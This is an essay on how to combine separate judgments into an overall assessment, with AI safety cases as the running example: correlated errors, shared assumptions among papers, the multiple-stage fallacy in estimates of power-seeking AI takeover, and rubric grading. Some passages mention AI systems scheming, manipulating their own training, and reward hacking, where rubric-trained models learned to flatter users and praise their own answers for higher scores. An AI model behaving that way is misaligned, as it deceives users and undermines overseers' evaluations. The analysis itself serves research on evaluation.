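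Majority voting works only if the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose each checker gets 2% of steps wrong, and half of those errors are on subtle flaws that everyone misses. Then all the checkers will be wrong together on 1% of steps. Three checkers will get all 50 steps right about 60% of the time, and a thousand would do hardly any better, because the chance of avoiding a shared error on every step is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. On a claim that most people get wrong, voting makes matters worse. If each checker independently has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three has a 35% chance.

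Shared mistakes are likely when people and AI systems check AI research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers share biases, and that AI agents may share training data and even weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Agents trained against the same reward model also inherit its biases. Training on human approval adds to the problem, because the errors that remain are mostly ones reviewers miss.

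Using AI systems as the extra checkers is cheap, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that it "manufactures false confidence" because the systems share blind spots. Their argument is economic rather than experimental, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is. Checkers with different training or methods should share fewer errors, but someone has to find out how different they really are.

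The Iraq estimate had fewer checks than usual. The agencies finished it in about three weeks and didn't send the draft to outside experts, although they normally would have. The vice chairman of the council that oversaw the work told the Committee that outsiders would have been an "amen chorus", since nobody held a different view. He meant that skipping the review did no harm, but if he was right about the experts, their agreement would have been very weak evidence for the estimate. He was probably exaggerating, because at least one participant, the Air Force, disagreed. Its footnote said that Iraq's small drones were more likely to be for other uses than for delivering biological weapons, and the Committee concluded that this matched the intelligence better than the main text did.

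### Ten papers that share an assumption

Shared errors can also make a large body of evidence weaker than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues argue that every paper about a new AI system could be correct, with its uncertainty stated accurately, and the overall safety assessment could still be badly overconfident. They imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming looks very unlikely, but if they all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory may be wrong, the risk is much higher.

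Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, but a hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a paper has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the system is safe and a 40% chance if it is unsafe. Each favourable paper then doubles the odds that the system is safe. If the odds start even, ten favourable papers raise them to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the system is unsafe.

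Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case each paper has an 80% chance of a favourable result whether or not the system is safe. Then

P(ten favourable | safe) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

P(ten favourable | unsafe) = 0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0216.

The odds that the system is safe are now only about 5 to 1, so there is a 17% chance that it is unsafe. More papers of the same kind would barely improve those odds.

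| Favourable papers | Odds of safety if the papers are independent | Odds of safety if the shared theory may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

With n papers and a probability q that the theory is wrong, the odds are

1 / ((1 − q)/2ⁿ + q),

which can never exceed 1/q. An eleventh favourable paper would move them from 4.98 to 4.99. A separate test that reduced q from 20% to 2% would raise them to about 48 to 1, so that is where the next research money should go.

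Reviewing each paper carefully wouldn't prevent the mistake. Suppose each reviewer allows for the chance that the theory is wrong and correctly reports that her paper multiplies the odds by 1.67 instead of 2. Someone who multiplies ten such factors together will get about 165 to 1, which is still 33 times too high, because they have counted the same doubt about the theory as ten separate doubts.

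The limit can be lower still if an unsafe system makes the assumption more likely to fail. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to manipulate its own training. Every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time. If a shared assumption would fail half the time when the system is unsafe, even a thousand favourable papers would give odds of only 2 to 1.

Something similar happened with Iraq. The Committee found that analysts shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and that this affected how they read almost everything. They took equipment with both civilian and military uses as a sign of weapons. They tended to dismiss informants who denied the programmes existed as lying or ignorant. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no weapons work at a suspected biological plant, analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience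 and Iraqi deception. If analysts would have read almost any finding as a sign of weapons, a long list of their readings was worth little more than a short one, as with the ten papers when their theory is wrong.

The estimate's claims about biological weapons had a simpler weakness. Analysts based them mainly on reports of mobile production vans, and most of those reports came from one informant, whom US agencies had never been able to question directly. The claims that depended on him were therefore no more reliable than he was, however many there were.

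### Writing the connections down

A Bayesian belief network is a diagram that records which claims affect which. Each uncertain claim is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first affects the second. Every node has a table of probabilities, one for each combination of answers to the claims that point to it. Write pa(xᵢ) for those claims. The probability of any complete set of answers is the product

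P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa(x₁)) × … × P(xₙ | pa(xₙ)).

Researchers have already proposed such networks for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), and Bowkis and colleagues mention them as a possible way to handle correlated evidence.

In the example of the ten papers, the network has two arrows pointing to each paper, one from the system's safety and one from the shared theory. It needs 42 probabilities: one for safety, one for the theory and four for each paper. Without the network, someone would have to supply 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 probabilities to cover every combination of the 12 claims. Each of the 42 is the answer to a narrow question, such as how likely a given paper's result would be if the theory were wrong and the system unsafe. So the network splits the judgment into pieces, and probability theory gives the rule for combining them.

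The rule gives the right answer only if the diagram is right. If someone leaves out the shared theory, the same arithmetic produces 1,024 to 1 and looks just as rigorous. A reviewer has to compare the papers to check for such omissions, because one paper won't show what the other nine assume. Some shared assumptions, such as a technique that two papers use, are easy to spot, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that others will be unknown.

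Comparing the papers in pairs may not be enough either, because uncertainties can be linked in the same way as the three heaters on one circuit. For example, you could toss two coins, then lay down a third with heads up if the first two match and tails up if they don't. Any two of the three coins are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

Checking a proposed connection is much easier than finding one. If an AI system suggested that all ten papers depend on the same theory, a reviewer could open the papers and check. An opponent in a debate would have a reason to suggest such connections. The reviewer would still have to estimate how likely the theory is to be wrong, a sub-claim that needs expert judgment. If two experts put it at 2% and 20%, one gets odds of 48 to 1 and the other 5 to 1, but they can at least see what they disagree about.

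It might be simpler to combine fewer papers. An AI agent could pick the most important ones, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust its choice. They also suggest having an agent carry out a few new studies designed to capture what a large collection of papers has shown. Developers would score the new studies by how well a second agent, seeing only those studies, could predict the old papers' conclusions. People could read the new studies more easily and would have fewer connections to map. But if the old papers share a mistake, new studies that let the second agent predict their conclusions perfectly will repeat it.

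### When multiplying gives too low an answer

A shared cause weakens the combined evidence when every piece points the same way, but it raises the odds that every step in a chain will hold. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets put his chance of winning at 75%. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25%.

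Multiplying was not the mistake. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

But each later probability has to assume that the earlier events have already happened, and a candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed. Suppose someone in 2015 had given Trump a 10% chance of being an exceptional candidate, who passes each stage with probability 95%, and a 90% chance of being an ordinary one, who passes each with probability 45%. Taken separately, every stage looks like a coin toss. But the chance of passing all six is

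0.1 × 0.95⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 8%,

which is five times the figure for six independent coin tosses. Once he has passed four stages, his chance of passing the other two is about 68%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that someone can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages, including things that later happen. People's estimates tend towards the middle of the scale, so every extra stage lowers the combined probability. Avoiding this requires giving some stages probabilities of 90% or more, which can look overconfident. Yudkowsky calls the approach "a doomed methodology" and advises against it.

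People also make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply probabilities. A burglar with a 90% chance of picking each of ten independent locks has only a 35% chance of opening them all, but many people would guess higher. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain this mistake. Perhaps people are used to situations where passing the early stages is a good sign for the later ones.

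The best-known dispute about this in AI safety is over the strategic question of whether AI systems that seek power will cause a catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the question into six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true. He gave each a probability, multiplied them, and got about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this much too low and gave his own rough figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

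| Premise (by 2070) | Soares's estimate |
|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 85% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 100% |
| It will be much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 90% |
| Some of the misaligned ones will seek power in ways that do great damage | 95% |
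| This will grow until humanity has lost all power | 95% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 100% |
| All six | 69% |

The product of 5% corresponds to an average of about 61% per premise, and the product of 69% to an average of 94%. Someone checking the two lists one premise at a time might well find both 61% and 94% defensible for a question this uncertain, yet the products differ by a factor of 14.

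Soares argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will put each of n premises near 50%, which pushes the total towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three, with Carlsmith's 5% in between. Soares noticed the same effect in his own figures when he split the question into three premises and got 77% instead of 69%.

Carlsmith replied that some claims really do need many things to go a certain way. For example, nobody should give a high probability to being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark shortly after winning the lottery. A good split has as many steps as the claim does, and a factor that affects several steps should be its own premise. For Trump, that premise would be that he is a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith thought a reasonable person could have largely unrelated doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive, whether it will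 be difficult to make safe and whether humanity will fail to make it safe. His own shorter version, with three premises, also came to about 5%, which is some evidence that the number of premises didn't determine his answer. But he already knew the six-premise answer, which may have influenced his figures.

He conceded that two of his premises might be more closely connected than he had assumed, since AI systems that do a trillion dollars of damage may often go on to take over. A year after the report, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*.

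Soares's most useful suggestion was to split the opposite answer into pieces too. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. If someone gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, survival is only 22.5% likely. Soares used these numbers to illustrate the method and didn't endorse them. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a similar concern, that Carlsmith asked how humanity might avoid catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

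Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't require all three conditions, since a researcher who isn't very competent might still solve a fairly easy problem. He is surely right, but his own list has the same problem. For example, AI systems could cause a catastrophe even if people had no strong incentive to build them. Carlsmith accepted that such routes exist and thought they accounted for well under half of the risk.

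Anyone can use Soares's suggestion to test a split. The chance of catastrophe and the chance of survival must add up to 100%, but 5% and 22.5% add up to only 27.5%, so a person who finds both lists convincing has made a mistake. One of the lists must include a step that isn't necessary, or some of the probabilities must be too low. The test doesn't show which, but it takes little effort and doesn't require knowing the right answer.

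### Verdicts that contradict each other

A panel can contradict itself even if every member is consistent. Legal scholars noticed this in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Three judges decide as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
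| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent with one another, but the majority's answers are not. The defendant loses if the court votes on the two premises and derives the verdict from them, but he wins if it votes on the verdict directly.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a starker example. Three employees consider whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore has a two-to-one majority, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice. If a foundation's panel split this way and the members' answers were combined premise by premise, the foundation would approve something that every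 member rejects.

List and Pettit proved that no alternative to majority voting fully solves this. Suppose that at least two people judge a set of claims that includes P, Q, "P and Q" and its negation. They want a rule that turns their individual judgments into a group judgment and meets three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are rational.
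- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which view.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a claim depends only on what people think of that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

They also want the group's judgments to be rational in the same sense as each person's, which means complete (for every claim, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). The theorem is that no rule can meet all these requirements.

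The three judges show why. Let P be that there was a valid contract and Q that the defendant broke it. P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat claims with equal support alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", and deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which it has rejected. The same argument works for any group of two or more, because some combination of individual views always gives these three claims equal support.

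A group therefore has to give something up, and List and Pettit discuss the options. Members could discuss the issues until their views line up, which gives up universal domain. Majority voting is consistent for an odd number of people if they can stand in a row so that, for each claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it, because the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. The group could also appoint someone to decide, which gives up anonymity. Or it could accept only claims with very strong support, which gives up completeness. With k claims, requiring support from more than (k − 1)/k of the members is enough to avoid contradiction, because each accepted claim then has so few opponents that at least one person, whose own views are consistent, accepts them all. For the court's three questions, the judges would have to be unanimous, so they would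 decide nothing.

Another option is to vote only on the premises and derive the rest, which gives up systematicity. This is how a split normally works. Whether it is better than voting on the conclusion depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently, and works out the verdict from her own answers. If the defendant really is liable, the panel reaches the right verdict 61% of the time by voting on the premises and 49% by voting on the conclusion. If there was a valid contract but he didn't break it, the panel clears him 83% of the time by voting on the premises and 89% by voting on the conclusion. If the question is instead whether a system is safe to release, a panel that fears approving a dangerous system more than delaying a safe one should vote on the conclusion. But people split judgments because they can't judge the conclusion,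 so they may not be able to vote on it.

As List and Pettit note, the theorem applies only to yes-or-no verdicts. If the panel instead reports the share of judges who accept each claim, it gets two-thirds for each premise and one-third for liability, which are consistent as probabilities. The conflict returns when someone turns each share into a yes or no.

Voting on the premises also gives a lot of power to whoever chooses them. Suppose three reviewers decide whether two tests both show that an AI system is safe. Reviewer 1 thinks only the first test shows it, reviewer 2 thinks only the second does, and reviewer 3 thinks both do. If someone asks them about each test separately, the majority says yes both times and the panel approves the system. Someone else might ask whether the first test shows that the system is safe, and then whether the two tests agree. The majority says yes to the first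 question and no to the second. Together, these answers imply that the second test doesn't show that the system is safe, so the panel rejects the system.

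## Formula or overall judgment: the record of structured assessment

A panel can read all the verdicts and form an overall impression instead of voting on each premise. Psychologists have spent about 70 years comparing such impressions with simple formulas applied to the same information, and the formulas usually do at least as well. This is the strongest evidence for splitting judgments, though most of it comes from studies of patients, students and job applicants, where researchers could later measure health or performance.

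### Patients, students and job applicants

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical combination, someone thinks the case over informally, perhaps after discussing it with others. In mechanical combination, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. Both methods can use the same information, which can include human judgments such as an interviewer's ratings.

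The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early comparisons in a 1954 book. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his contribution, says the book put the issue at the centre of applied psychology. By 1965 Meehl knew of only one study in which clinical judgment had done better, and a colleague soon disputed that one.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than clinical ones on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinical predictions were in 6% to 16%. The two methods performed about equally in many studies, but a formula is usually cheaper than an expert.

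The gap is often wider in hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with later outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Formula | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
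| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and in many cases had more information about the applicants than the formula used.

Researchers often choose a formula's weights to fit the same people they test it on, which makes the formula look better than it is. Under the strictest correction Kuncel and colleagues made for this, the formula kept its lead over overall judgment on three of the five outcomes, and neither method did better on the other two. Before any correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a study of 38 students in which the correlation was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula. The faculty had one more measure of achievement than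 the formula did.

Correlations like these are less impressive than they may sound. If predictions and performance both follow bell curves, a method with correlation r picks the better of two random applicants with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

With a correlation of 0.28, the better of two applicants would be chosen about 59% of the time, and with 0.44, about 64%. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the studies often covered only people who had been selected and measured performance imperfectly. A method can clearly beat expert judgment and still choose the worse applicant about a third of the time.

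### Why a crude formula does so well

In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. They rated several features of each biopsy, then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the features predicted it. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) uses this study to argue that experts are much better at knowing what to look for than at combining the information.

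Dawes also showed that the formula can be very simple. He compared judges with several formulas on five datasets. One formula imitated each judge, using the weights that best reproduced her past ratings. Another used weights of random size, with signs chosen in advance so that a favourable score always counted in favour. A third put the items on a common scale and weighted them equally. The last used weights fitted to some of the real outcomes and tested on others.

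| Prediction | Judges | Imitation of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 students, by Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Same grades, by Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty's later ratings of 111 students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
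| Values that researchers gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The 0.19 figure is unreliable because it comes from only 23 of the 111 students, but the pattern is similar in the other rows. A formula that imitates a judge predicts better than the judge does. It has no information that she lacks, so its advantage must come from consistency. A judge may give more weight to past achievements for one candidate than for another, and these changes in weighting usually make her less accurate.

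The lens model, a standard way of analysing such judgments, separates this problem from the problem of poor weights. Let R be the accuracy of the best simple formula, G the correlation between its predictions and those of the formula the judge implicitly uses, and S the correlation between her ratings and that implicit formula. If she has no useful insight beyond the formula, her accuracy is

r = G × R × S.

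Suppose R is 0.6, G is 0.9 and S is 0.7. The judge's accuracy is then about 0.38. A formula that imitates her removes her inconsistency and raises accuracy to 0.54. Correcting her weights adds only another 0.06. The full equation also has a term for insights the formula misses, but according to Kuncel and colleagues, studies usually find that this term is zero or very small.

Such insights do exist. Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But experts' judgments rarely beat formulas, as they would if experts overruled formulas only for reasons that good.

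Overall impressions can also count the same evidence twice. An investor who loves a company's product demonstration may rate its managers more highly as a result, then treat the product and the managers as two separate reasons to invest. A formula prevents this only if the ratings are made independently. If one person rates everything after seeing the demonstration, adding up her ratings will count the demonstration several times.

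The exact weights often matter little because different weightings tend to rank cases in a similar order. If X and Y are uncorrelated qualities measured on the same scale, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8, even though one gives Y twice the weight of X and the other does the reverse. Dawes notes that this holds as long as the qualities are not negatively correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the two scores have a correlation of

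(4 + 5ρ)/(5 + 4ρ).

Suppose two scores combine the same two standardized measures, but one gives the first measure twice the weight of the second and the other does the reverse. If the correlation between the measures is ρ, the correlation between the scores is (4 + 5ρ)/(5 + 4ρ). This is 0.93 for ρ = 0.5, 0.5 for ρ = −0.5, and zero for ρ = −0.8. Good students tend to do well on several measures at once, so almost any sensible weights will identify them. But lighter bridges are usually weaker, so the choice of a bridge design depends heavily on the weights, and there is no general result showing that equal weights are good enough.

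The formulas also assume that more of each quality is always better, whatever the levels of the others. The qualities can still interact to some extent. The researchers who assigned values to the ellipses multiplied their size, shape and greyness in pairs, yet a simple sum still had a correlation of 0.97 with the result. The laptop that overheated breaks the assumption, because a sum that gave points for a fast processor and a thin case would rank it first.

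### Ratings first, intuition last

In the mid-1950s the Israeli army asked Kahneman, then a lieutenant, to design an interview for combat recruits. The interviewers had been talking to each recruit until they had a sense of how good a soldier he would be. Kahneman had just read Meehl's book. He chose six traits, including sense of duty, sociability and energy, and wrote questions about each. The interviewers had to score one trait before asking about the next.

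The interviewers hated the rating procedure. In Alliance for Decision Education's podcast interview *Deciding, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman recalls one telling him, "You are turning us into robots." He offered a compromise in which they could close their eyes after completing all six ratings and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

The average of the six ratings predicted later performance better than the old interviews had. To Kahneman's surprise, the final intuitive rating did just as well as that average and added new information, so combining the two gave the best prediction.

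Suppose that the average and the intuitive rating each have a correlation v with later performance and a correlation ρ with each other. The mean of the two then has a correlation of

v × √(2/(1 + ρ)).

If v is 0.3 and ρ is 0.6, this is about 0.34. The gain is small, but getting it takes only a few seconds per interview. Kahneman's accounts don't include the army's actual correlations.

He thinks the order matters because people form impressions quickly and then spend the rest of an interview justifying them. That is plausible, but the army's experience doesn't isolate the effect of the order, because the new interview also had better questions. The final rating might have improved even if the interviewers had given it halfway through.

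*Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), describes a 2022 reanalysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues in which structured interviews were the strongest predictor of job performance, ahead of cognitive ability tests.

### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony extended the army's method to business strategy in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). They call it the Mediating Assessments Protocol. For a board considering whether to buy another company, it works like this:

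1. Before the evaluation begins, the board chooses a handful of key topics, such as expected savings, hidden liabilities and the quality of the other company's managers.
2. A team investigates and writes a chapter on each topic. Each chapter ends with a rating of how strongly its evidence favours or opposes the deal, leaving aside how important the topic is. The team has to base the rating only on the facts in that chapter.
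3. The board takes the chapters in order. Members first decide individually whether they accept the proposed rating, then discuss it as a group. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole.
4. Once every topic has a rating, the board looks at all the ratings together, discusses the deal and votes.

The board can stop early if it finds something that would end the deal by itself, such as accounting fraud. It should begin with any topic that could settle the matter. For a new technology, the board should assess whether it will work before assessing how much it will cost.

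A venture capital firm that used the method also ranked each founder against dozens of founders it already knew. Such a ranking gives the firm's members a common meaning for words like "strong", which one person may use as praise and another to express doubt politely. When companies check, they often find that supposedly interchangeable professionals give assessments that differ by 50% or more.

The protocol addresses several of the problems with splits. It fixes the list of topics before anyone has a favourite answer, and it keeps an impression of one topic from influencing the others. The final step is also easier than the original question, since the board considers a short profile instead of hundreds of pages. But people still combine the assessments by judgment, the step at which the studies of formulas found experts weakest. The article advises against explicit weights because executives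 reject them and they leave no room for intuition about how the topics interact.

The army's results don't quite support that choice. They showed that intuition was useful when averaged with the separate ratings, whereas the protocol lets board members make the final decision by intuition. A board could easily also calculate a simple average and ask members to explain any large gap between their vote and the average.

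Direct evidence for the protocol is thin. Members of the venture capital firm said it saved time and pointed to several investments where they believed it had led to a better decision. The MIT Sloan Management Review article says any quantitative effects will take years to assess. According to the NZ Herald, Kahneman described one of the protocol's essential purposes as "to delay intuition", and a board could do that whether or not the ratings predict anything.

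### Splitting a forecast

Some judgments are estimates of a number, and these can be split into the steps of a calculation. To estimate how many piano tuners work in a city, someone might multiply the number of pianos by the tunings each needs in a year, then divide by the number of tunings one person can do in that time.

MacGregor and Armstrong tested when splitting an estimate into parts helps in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994). In their reanalysis of two earlier studies, splitting improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were extreme and very uncertain, but not on six others. They then had 280 people make 1,078 estimates for ten problems and found the same pattern. When the answer wasn't extreme and uncertain, splitting often made the estimates worse.

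Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 10, and that someone can split it into three numbers, each typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of

2^√3 ≈ 3.3,

which is a big improvement. But if the direct guess is wrong only by a factor of 2 and each part by a factor of 1.6, the product is wrong by a factor of about 2.3. Each part is easier to estimate than the whole, and the split still makes the answer slightly worse. So it isn't enough for people to judge each piece more reliably than the whole, the standard that Bowkis and colleagues suggest. The pieces have to be better by enough to make up for the errors that accumulate when someone combines them. The errors may also share a cause. If someone underestimates all three numbers by a factor of 2, the product is too low by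 a factor of 8.

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, asked people to give ranges of possible values with probabilities, either for a quantity directly or for its parts. Splitting the quantity didn't make the results more accurate, and it didn't bring people's stated confidence closer to how often they were right. This is a warning for strategic assessments, where an honest statement of uncertainty often matters more than the central estimate.

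### Rubrics for language models

AI developers now use structured assessment on a much larger scale than any army or company. They evaluate language models with rubrics, lists of criteria that a grader applies one at a time. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria that 262 doctors helped write. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An AI grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the highest possible sum.

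PaperBench, another OpenAI test from 2025, asks AI systems to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide each task into a tree of smaller and smaller parts, with 8,316 leaves across all the papers. A grader marks each leaf as passed or failed, and the score for every larger part is a weighted average of the scores of the parts directly below it. This is close to a claim tree with a formula at every branch. It works partly because the people who drew the trees already understood each paper as a whole.

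A weighted sum lets good points make up for bad ones. Suppose an answer to a medical question meets ten criteria worth 5 points each but loses 10 points for recommending a fatal dose. It scores 40 out of 50, or 80%. A doctor who read the same list and gave one overall grade would fail it. The rubric could instead make not recommending a fatal dose a separate condition that every answer has to meet.

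Gunjal and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of grade in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where they used rubrics to train models as well as to evaluate them. In one version the reward was a weighted sum,

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ),

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. In the other, an AI grader read the whole list and gave a single overall grade. The overall grade produced the better model. It also beat training on overall grades given without a list, by up to about 30% on HealthBench.

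This result seems to favor the army's method, in which an overall judgment follows a structured look at the parts, and to conflict with the finding that formulas beat judges. One possible reason is that an AI grader is more consistent than a human one, so a formula has less inconsistency to remove. Another is that the weights in the sum were rough. But HealthBench is itself a rubric marked by an AI system, so the experiment shows only that training with one kind of list raised scores on another. Grove and colleagues, by contrast, could compare predictions with what happened to people.

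A model trained with a rubric can learn to exploit it, a problem the older studies mostly avoided. Job applicants rarely know the formula, and a formula that predicts well may stop working if they learn it. A model in training, however, gets thousands of attempts, each rewarded according to the rubric. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that their models learned to open with compliments to the user and to praise their own answers, which raised their scores without improving the answers. The researchers then added criteria that penalized such tricks.

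Adding criteria works for tricks that someone has noticed. But suppose a rubric lists eight equally important items and omits two that each matter four times as much. Before training, a model's answers cover five of the eight and one of the two, so they score 63% on the rubric and deserve 56% (9/16). If training leads the model to cover all eight and drop the other two to save space, the rubric score rises to 100% while the quality falls to 50%. A grader giving an overall grade might catch the loss if they think of the missing items, but people tend to overlook whatever a list leaves out.

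### Choices that come only once

Formulas have advantages in hiring that they lack in strategic choices. Researchers could test hiring formulas on hundreds of applicants whose performance they later measured, and long experience had shown which qualities to look for. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty has one case and no tested list of factors to consider.

Dawes thought formulas could still help. Graduate schools want to choose students who will have fulfilling careers, but nobody can measure that until 20 years later, if at all. A school can still pick qualities that probably help and weight them equally. Dawes saw no reason to expect overall judgment to do better on distant outcomes, since it does worse on those that researchers can measure. His argument is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that experts are good at big decisions, but it doesn't show that the formula is any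 good. For supervising an AI system, whether the formula is good matters more than whether it beats an unaided expert.

He describes a decision in Denver much closer to a strategic choice. In 1974 the police wanted bullets that would better stop people from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the proposed bullets caused worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, instead split the decision into separate questions. Policymakers chose three criteria: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones.

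The chosen bullet stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them seriously or threaten bystanders. The city council and all the other parties accepted it. The split worked because it assigned each question to people who could answer it, and because it showed that stopping power and serious injury depended on different properties of a bullet. Since the chosen bullet was better than the old one on every count, any positive weights would have favoured it, not just the equal weights used. The weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets that no other bullet beat outright.

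In early 1975, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was trying to negotiate an agreement between Israel and Egypt. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, wanted his own analysis of what would follow if the talks failed. In *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*, Lanir and Kahneman (2006) describe how they split the question. They considered five possible results of the talks, one success and four kinds of failure. They also listed 22 events that might seriously worry a leader, such as all-out war with Syria or expulsion from the United Nations. Each event had to be defined precisely enough that a clairvoyant could say whether it would happen.

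Nineteen people estimated the probability of each event under each result, in interviews that lasted about three hours. They judged that 12 of the events didn't depend on the talks at all, seven depended on whether the talks succeeded, and only three depended on how they failed. The main harm from failure was a higher risk of war. Analysts with access to secret intelligence gave much the same answers as academics and other officials. It was also hard to tell hawks from doves clearly by their answers, which is encouraging, although 19 people are too few to prove much.

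Lanir and Kahneman had deliberately not asked leaders to put numbers on how bad each event would be, as a full decision analysis requires, because they thought this was unrealistic. Without those numbers, no formula could turn the probabilities into a recommendation. The readers had to do that themselves, and they showed little interest in the probabilities. The ministry's director-general called it a small difference when told that failure would make war with Syria 10 percentage points more likely, although in expected value that increase is as bad as a tenth of a war.

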